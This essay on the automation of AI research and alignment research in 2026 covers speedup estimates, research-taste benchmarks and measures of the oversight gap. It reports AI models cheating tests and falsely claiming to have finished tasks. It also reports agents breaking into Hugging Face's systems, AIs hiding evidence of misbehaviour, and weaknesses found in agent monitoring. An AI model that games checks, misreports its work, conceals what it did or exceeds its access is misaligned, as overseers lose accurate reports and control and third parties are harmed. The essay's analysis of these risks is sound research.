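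Fable 5 did poorly partly because it gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although it was instructed not to. It agreed with the researcher on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but on only about four of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. This fairly specific mistake therefore accounts for much of the gap.

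The comparison with people is also less clear than it looks from the two percentages. The researchers discussed the proposals in pairs before giving their final scores, and the models didn't. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After a reader raised this in the comments on *TASTE*, one of its creators conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

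The 53% agreement may matter more for the timing of automation than the models' scores. If experienced people can't agree on which proposals are good, developers have little to train AI on and can't easily tell when it has become better than people. In Baig and colleagues' study, discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only large differences in score raised it further. This is only a partial remedy, because the filters leave out cases on which researchers disagree, and a real research program has to decide those too.

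Another difference is that the evaluation from P-Zero Research compares an AI's choices with results, while *TASTE* compares them with researchers' opinions. A model with excellent taste in safety research could therefore score badly on *TASTE* if the researchers were wrong. At present nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the model's poor taste or the researchers' mistakes.

Companies will probably keep improving AI's taste in research with verifiable results, since they can train for it directly. One of *TASTE*'s creators told readers he is unsure whether this taste will extend to safety research that is hard to check. He suspects that if taste carried over easily, models would already be much better than they are. If it doesn't carry over, a forecast of when AI will match the best researchers' taste could be right for capability research but years too early for alignment research.

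### Poor alignment as a limit on usefulness

The lag might be shorter if AI has to become better aligned before it can do much research of any kind. The forecaster Halstead suggested in August that poor alignment could become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. Unreliable work has already reduced coding uplift, so a forecast that extends the uplift trend partly accounts for this unreliability. But if AI needs both technical skill and reliability, and reliability improves more slowly, additional skill will help less and less.

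Suppose a piece of work takes AI an hour to produce and a person an hour to check. If AI learns to produce it in a minute, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. Speeding it up further requires people to check less, which they can safely do only if the AI is more trustworthy.

Greenblatt reports serious losses of this kind in his own attempts to automate safety projects. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, and AI tended to stop too soon. According to figures collected by AI Security Institute researchers, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of cases.

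Companies lose money when their AI behaves like this, so they have a strong reason to fix it. On the optimistic view, the methods that make AI more useful, such as training it to follow instructions and report its results honestly, also make it safer to use. Carlsmith's point that companies have a reason to get better at evaluating AI's work supports this view.

*Aligning Autoresearch* applies this idea to AI research. It trains agents to work better with people by having them practice with simulated human collaborators, and to write more clearly by grading their text against experts' standards. The aim is to make agents both more capable and better aligned. If capability research depended on such methods, AI would have to become a reasonably honest colleague before it could speed up that research dramatically, and by then it would help with alignment research too.

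However, developers can make AI more useful without making it better aligned. Greenblatt kept the AI from skipping much of the work by using better prompts and software that made it continue. The AI then finished more of its tasks, but its motives and habits had not changed. A company under pressure from competitors could do the same on a much larger scale.

Commercial pressure is also best at fixing faults that people notice. The AI Security Institute's researchers point out that training AI to win people's approval removes only the errors they notice. AI could therefore become dependable for capability research, where errors are easier to catch, while remaining unreliable for interpreting alignment results. In that case, the effort to make AI useful would make alignment research lag further behind.

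### What a separate automation share would measure

An example with invented percentages shows how far the automation of alignment research could diverge from that of other AI research, even if AI does each type of work equally well in both.

| Kind of work | Share that AI can do | Weight in capability research | Weight in alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 95% | 40% | 30% |
| Experiments with a clear score | 80% | 35% | 20% |
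| Interpretation | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Conceptual work | 10% | 10% | 25% |

AI would then have automated about 72% of capability research and 55% of alignment research. This would speed up labor by a factor of 3.5 in capability research and 2.2 in alignment research, using the simple formula 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share. If AI went on to master all of the engineering and scored experiments, the factors would rise to 5.1 and 2.5, so alignment research would fall further behind as AI got better at checkable work.

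To replace these invented numbers, someone would first have to find out what tasks alignment researchers do and how much each one contributes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research, because forecasters now rely heavily on trends that are easy to measure. Alignment research needs its own weights for each task, and counting experiments would give the wrong ones, since AI can run hundreds of scored experiments that together matter less than one good decision about what to measure.

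A useful measure would also count a method as successful only if it worked outside the setting in which AI found it. The method that Wen and colleagues moved to Anthropic's production systems would not meet that standard, despite its good score on the original task. For interpretation and conceptual work, the tests by Kirgis and colleagues are a reasonable model, because people who have spent months on a question judge AI's answer to it. Such tests take a lot of work, and a reliable estimate would need many more than two papers.

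The calculation must also include the time people spend checking the AI's work. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and verify if developers reward only results. If checking eventually took as long as doing the research, automation would save no human labor, however much AI produced.

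Finally, the measure would have to include an estimate of the errors that nobody notices. Researchers could plant known mistakes in finished alignment studies and count how many the reviewers, human or AI, find. This would probably make checking look more reliable than it is, because AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to plant. Researchers at the AI Security Institute give the example of an AI that builds a test for scheming and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

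## How much of AI research is automated in late 2026, and whether either threshold has been crossed

Most of the detailed evidence on how much of AI research is now automated comes from one company, Anthropic. This evidence covers AI research as a whole, so it can't show whether alignment research has kept up. The estimates range from almost no speedup to a twelvefold one, partly because some measure who wrote the code, others how fast people work, and others how fast the models improve.

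### Anthropic's figures and attempts to check them

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, so the figure depends on how well Claude judges its own contribution.

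Claude's share of the code is much higher. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Anthropic also surveys its staff, who in spring 2026 put their coding uplift at about 4x on average, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. People also misjudge their own speed. Kwa (2026) recalls a 2025 METR experiment in which open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

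In a later study, METR measured a coding speedup of only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Greenblatt privately estimated a 1.7x speedup for all the labor in AI research. The speedup for coding alone would presumably be higher, since AI helps most there.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.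 The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in a few weeks, or AI's help has so far only kept progress from slowing down.

### How AI can write 90% of the code and speed up research only a little

Writing code takes up only part of an engineer's time. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them typing code, 10 planning and fixing it, and 20 on experiments, reading and meetings. If AI writes 90% of the lines, that saves 9 hours. If explaining the tasks to the AI and checking its code takes 4 extra hours, the same work takes 35 hours, a speedup of 1.14x, which is within METR's measured range.

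Checking could become a larger share of the total work as AI writes more code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

AI also leads people to write more code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate how much the extra code raises researchers' output. In the simplest version of his model, output grows by a factor of M^β, where M is the growth in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers get √8, or about 2.8, times as much done. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

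The overall gain in research hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers stop coding once they have enough code, so an eightfold increase in code means that AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If it substitutes well, researchers spend most of their time coding, and making each hour about 5 times as productive is enough to produce the same increase. In both cases, they get between 2.7 and 3 times as much research done.

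Kwa points out that this stability is a mathematical coincidence. The effect of substitution almost cancels out when M is close to e², or about 7.4. At the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, the same model gives an uplift of about 3.7x if code substitutes poorly for other work and about 12x if it substitutes well, so lines of code have become a much worse guide to the speed of research.

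They may also have been misleading before. Kwa lists several reasons why eight times the code could be worth less than it seems:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this lowers his estimate to around 2x.
- People write some code that wasn't worth writing before.
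- Some people may write more code than is useful because doing it with AI is fun.

Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He converts this to research speed using a formula from Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, 2.5 times the labor makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for 60% to 80% of AI progress, overall progress is then 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, so AI can write nearly all the code without doubling the pace of progress.

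### METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled

These conversions all start from people's work and estimate its effect on AI. METR also tried to measure the effect directly. A small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October examining research at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing.

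METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3.

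Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind them. Nor can outsiders see the acceleration clearly in released models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models show more than a single jump, although the public models alone could be read as one jump with Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend.

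METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. After accounting for this extra compute, he puts AI's own share below 50%. By a rough calculation with Greenblatt's formula, labor accounts for 55% of the gain in software if labor and compute for experiments grow by the same factor, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

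Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's factor of 2 to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Training compute is growing at about its old rate, so software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so labor must grow by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers have also been using up the easier ideas faster than before, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labor. She estimates an uplift of about 10x, equivalent to every researcher having ten days for each calendar day.

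Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report for their internal models. But the agreement is weak support, given how badly people have judged their own speed before. Cotra also assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than usual, so her estimate would be lower if Tadepalli is right.

Whatever the exact figure, METR's result surprised people who follow this closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's result also fits *AI 2027* fairly well. Doubling the speed of overall progress implies software progress at close to 3 times its old speed, which is the speedup the scenario gives Agent-2 in January 2027.

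Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

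Such extrapolations depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027. An S-curve, which rises fastest in the middle, reaches 50% in October 2026 when drawn through the same two figures.

### The work that remains with people

The 26% figure combines tasks that require very different amounts of human work. Epoch AI has divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems or keeping a large cluster of chips working. Its researchers rate each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement).

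The upper half of this scale helps distinguish kinds of automation that a single percentage combines. At 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. An AI that leads a quarter of a company's research under supervision sounds like a 4 on that quarter, and the company still needs people there who can tell when the AI has gone wrong.

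Research judgment is the main thing left to people. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that AI had sped up engineering far more than research judgment. The gap is closing, though. In an internal test described by The Next Web, Anthropic had Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions and compared its choices with the human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

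Epoch AI makes especially fine distinctions among tasks that need taste, because people disagree most about those. One such task is deciding whether to use a promising training method on a much larger model. A wrong decision can waste an expensive training run, and nobody finds out until the run is well under way. Epoch AI also contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which resembles the tasks in existing benchmarks, with coordinating five projects that share a million lines of code and have no clear standard of success. AI can score very well on the first kind of task while people still do most of the second.

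The ratings are Epoch AI's judgments, and its researchers invite corrections. They also warn that AI may not need to automate every task on the list. For example, people write memos to explain their findings to each other, but AIs might share what they have learned in some other way. AI research could then speed up dramatically while many tasks still had low ratings.

Benchmarks are becoming less useful for measuring how much AI research remains to be automated. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks at least 16 hours long, near the limit of what METR could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concludes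 that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evidence from inside AI companies therefore matters more, but the companies have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

### Whether AI has passed the 20% mark

We can put the estimates on a common scale with the simple formula from earlier, in which automating a share f of the work speeds up labor by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

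| Estimate | Labor speedup | Equivalent share automated |
|---|---|---|
| METR's measurement | 1.04–1.2, coding only | 4–17% of coding |
| Work led by Claude, August 2026 | 1.35 | 26% of AI research |
| Greenblatt's private estimate | 1.7 | 41% of AI research |
| Kwa's estimate for spring 2026 | 2.5 | 60% of AI research |
| Anthropic's staff survey, spring 2026 | 4, coding only | 75% of coding |
| Cotra's estimate for October 2026 | about 10 | 90% of AI research |

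AI has therefore automated more than 20% of AI research at Anthropic, according to every estimate that covers research as a whole. The only estimate below 20% is METR's, which covers only coding, and METR considers it too low. The estimates also come from different months over a period when AI was improving quickly.

The 26% figure implies a smaller speedup than the other estimates for research because it counts only the work that Claude leads. Claude also assists with much of the rest. If that help made people twice as fast at the remaining 74%, for instance, the total speedup would be 2.7x instead of 1.35x.

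The share is lower under a stricter definition that counts only work done without human steering or contribution. About 12% of code changes at Google DeepMind met that standard, so AI had fully automated less than 20% of the company's coding. Anthropic's share could also be low by that standard, even if AI did most of the work there.

Davidson's 20%-AI refers to cognitive tasks in the whole economy, which none of these figures measure. In some of his simulations, AI does about 40% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks. The estimates in the table lie on both sides of 40%, so they are compatible with AI being a little short of 20%-AI, close to it or well past it.

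These figures correspond to different points on Greenblatt's scale. METR's overall speedup of about 2 is slightly more than he expected from 3x AI, while Cotra's labor speedup of 10 matches his 10x AI, which he expected to make progress about 3.2 times as fast. If Cotra is right that easy ideas are running out, that explains part of the difference, because AI has then become more capable than the pace of progress suggests.

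AI is clearly useful enough to serve as an assistant, which only requires helping with coding and experiments. It is less certain that AI has reached the level of bulk labor, where it does most of the work. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, and probably a smaller share of its alignment research, if that work is harder to check. These figures are not evidence that AI is ready to be put in charge.

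### What the companies say about their own thresholds

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the company crosses it when its AI improves at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI doing the research is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's statements have moved steadily closer to that threshold.

- **April 2026.** In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI.
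- **August 2026.** In its risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code merged into production.
- **September 2026.** The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more, according to Mowshowitz. Another system card, for a Haiku model, had about 1.7x.
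- **November 2026.** Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The public version of the August report left out how close the decision was. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

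METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Cotra goes further and reads METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

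Whether she is right depends on how strictly one reads the part about AI's contribution. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Tadepalli puts that figure below 1.5. But he also argues that Anthropic has reason to buy more computing power because AI makes its researchers more productive, and one could reasonably count that extra computing power as an effect of AI too.

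Kwa shows how this kind of rule could miss very fast progress. Suppose a company's computing power grows eightfold in two years, while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula puts the AI contribution at just 2, the threshold. But with the added computing power, research would be moving about 5 times as fast, and people would have to keep up with all of that progress, whatever its cause.

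A finding of no significant speedup at Google DeepMind would put the company below its 2025 threshold, for which its example was a doubling of progress. OpenAI has confirmed a Critical rating for Astra in hacking, but not in self-improvement. The companies may have reached different conclusions because they use AI to different extents, or because they measure it differently. Nobody can tell which without outside access to all of them.

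### Loss of control before full automation

According to METR's *Updates*, METR's president testified to the US Senate about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. At that time, people still did or directed most AI research, and Anthropic estimated that its overall speedup was below 2x.

The incident is evidence that serious loss of control can begin before AI research is fully automated. A company that waited for full automation before installing strong safeguards would have been too late for this incident. METR had made a similar point in May, when it found that Anthropic, in arguing that risk was low, had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

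It is weaker evidence about AI that could disempower humanity. The agents caused harm that their developer didn't intend, but people stopped them and went on running the company. Someone who thinks the danger begins at full automation can accept all of this, because their concern is what the AI's successors will be able to do after a year of very fast progress.

The incident does suggest that countermeasures are worse than many people had assumed, and the danger threshold depends on them. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar test at Anthropic in March also found some. These tests give the companies a chance to fix problems before an AI exploits them. But if two people can find several weaknesses in three weeks, a large group of capable AIs could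 probably find more.

Faster progress leaves less time for those repairs. In the earlier example of a company that takes three months to test a model, doubling the pace of progress raises the newest model's effective compute from 1.8 to 3.2 times that of the tested model. At five times the pace, the factor is 18, so test results are less out of date at double the pace than they would be near full automation.

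Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

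A model can be unsafe to release without being able to take over the world. It might help criminals hack into hospitals, or sometimes ignore its users' instructions. The reported difficulty in containing the models is more relevant to the danger threshold, but Axios's account doesn't establish how close they are to it. METR and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low for models from July, which doesn't settle whether it is low for newer ones.

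The staff debate about keeping such models internal matters here because AI research happens inside the companies. An unreleased model could still write the code for its successor, run the experiments and look for flaws in the safety tests. As Anthropic said in its response to Axios, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use would also expose the company's alignment research to any model that was good at the work but hard to control.

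### Measuring oversight and safety progress

Automation figures alone can't show whether people are keeping control of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much people provide. Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to correct it.

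Automation can widen or narrow this gap. AI leaves detailed logs, can help people check other AIs' work, and can be monitored constantly without the objections employees might raise. But automation also produces more work to check. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and a company that needs fewer researchers may stop employing the people who could have checked the AI.

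Chan and colleagues suggest several measures that companies could start with:

- **AI's part in high-stakes decisions** shows whether people have begun to hand over judgment as well as labor.
- **Researchers' use of their time** shows whether the hours that AI saves go into checking its work or into starting more projects.
- **Lists of AI's permissions** show what a misbehaving AI could reach without first breaking through a safeguard.
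- **Incidents of subversion** are cases in which AI tried to get around the people in charge of it.
- **Reviews of past oversight** look back for faults in AI's work that human checks missed. Chan and colleagues expect these to take the most effort.

The measures are most useful together. A company might let AI make more of its important decisions because the AI has become more reliable, but if reviews also found more faults in the AI's work, the same change would be a serious warning. Headcount and the division of computing power could help show how far automation had gone, and outsiders could estimate both from public information. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry-wide totals.

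A low number of subversion incidents could mean that AIs behaved well or that they hid what they did. METR warned in October that AIs had begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system. An incident count is more informative if people regularly test whether the monitoring would catch an AI trying to avoid it.

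Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare progress in automating safety research and capability research. They suspect safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. The easiest method is to test AI on both kinds of work and ask both groups of researchers how much it helps them. A trial that gives AI to some researchers and not to others would be more reliable, but it takes far more effort, and METR has had trouble finding people willing to work without AI.

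Staff surveys could be more useful for comparing how much AI speeds up capability and safety research than for measuring either speedup. If both groups overestimate AI's help by about the same factor, the ratio between their estimates will still be about right. For example, if capability researchers report a 6x speedup and safety researchers report 3x, but both figures are double the true ones, the real speedups are 3x and 1.5x, and the ratio is still two to one. The comparison would fail if safety researchers were more skeptical of AI, or if they counted unreliable results as progress because they had no good way to check them.
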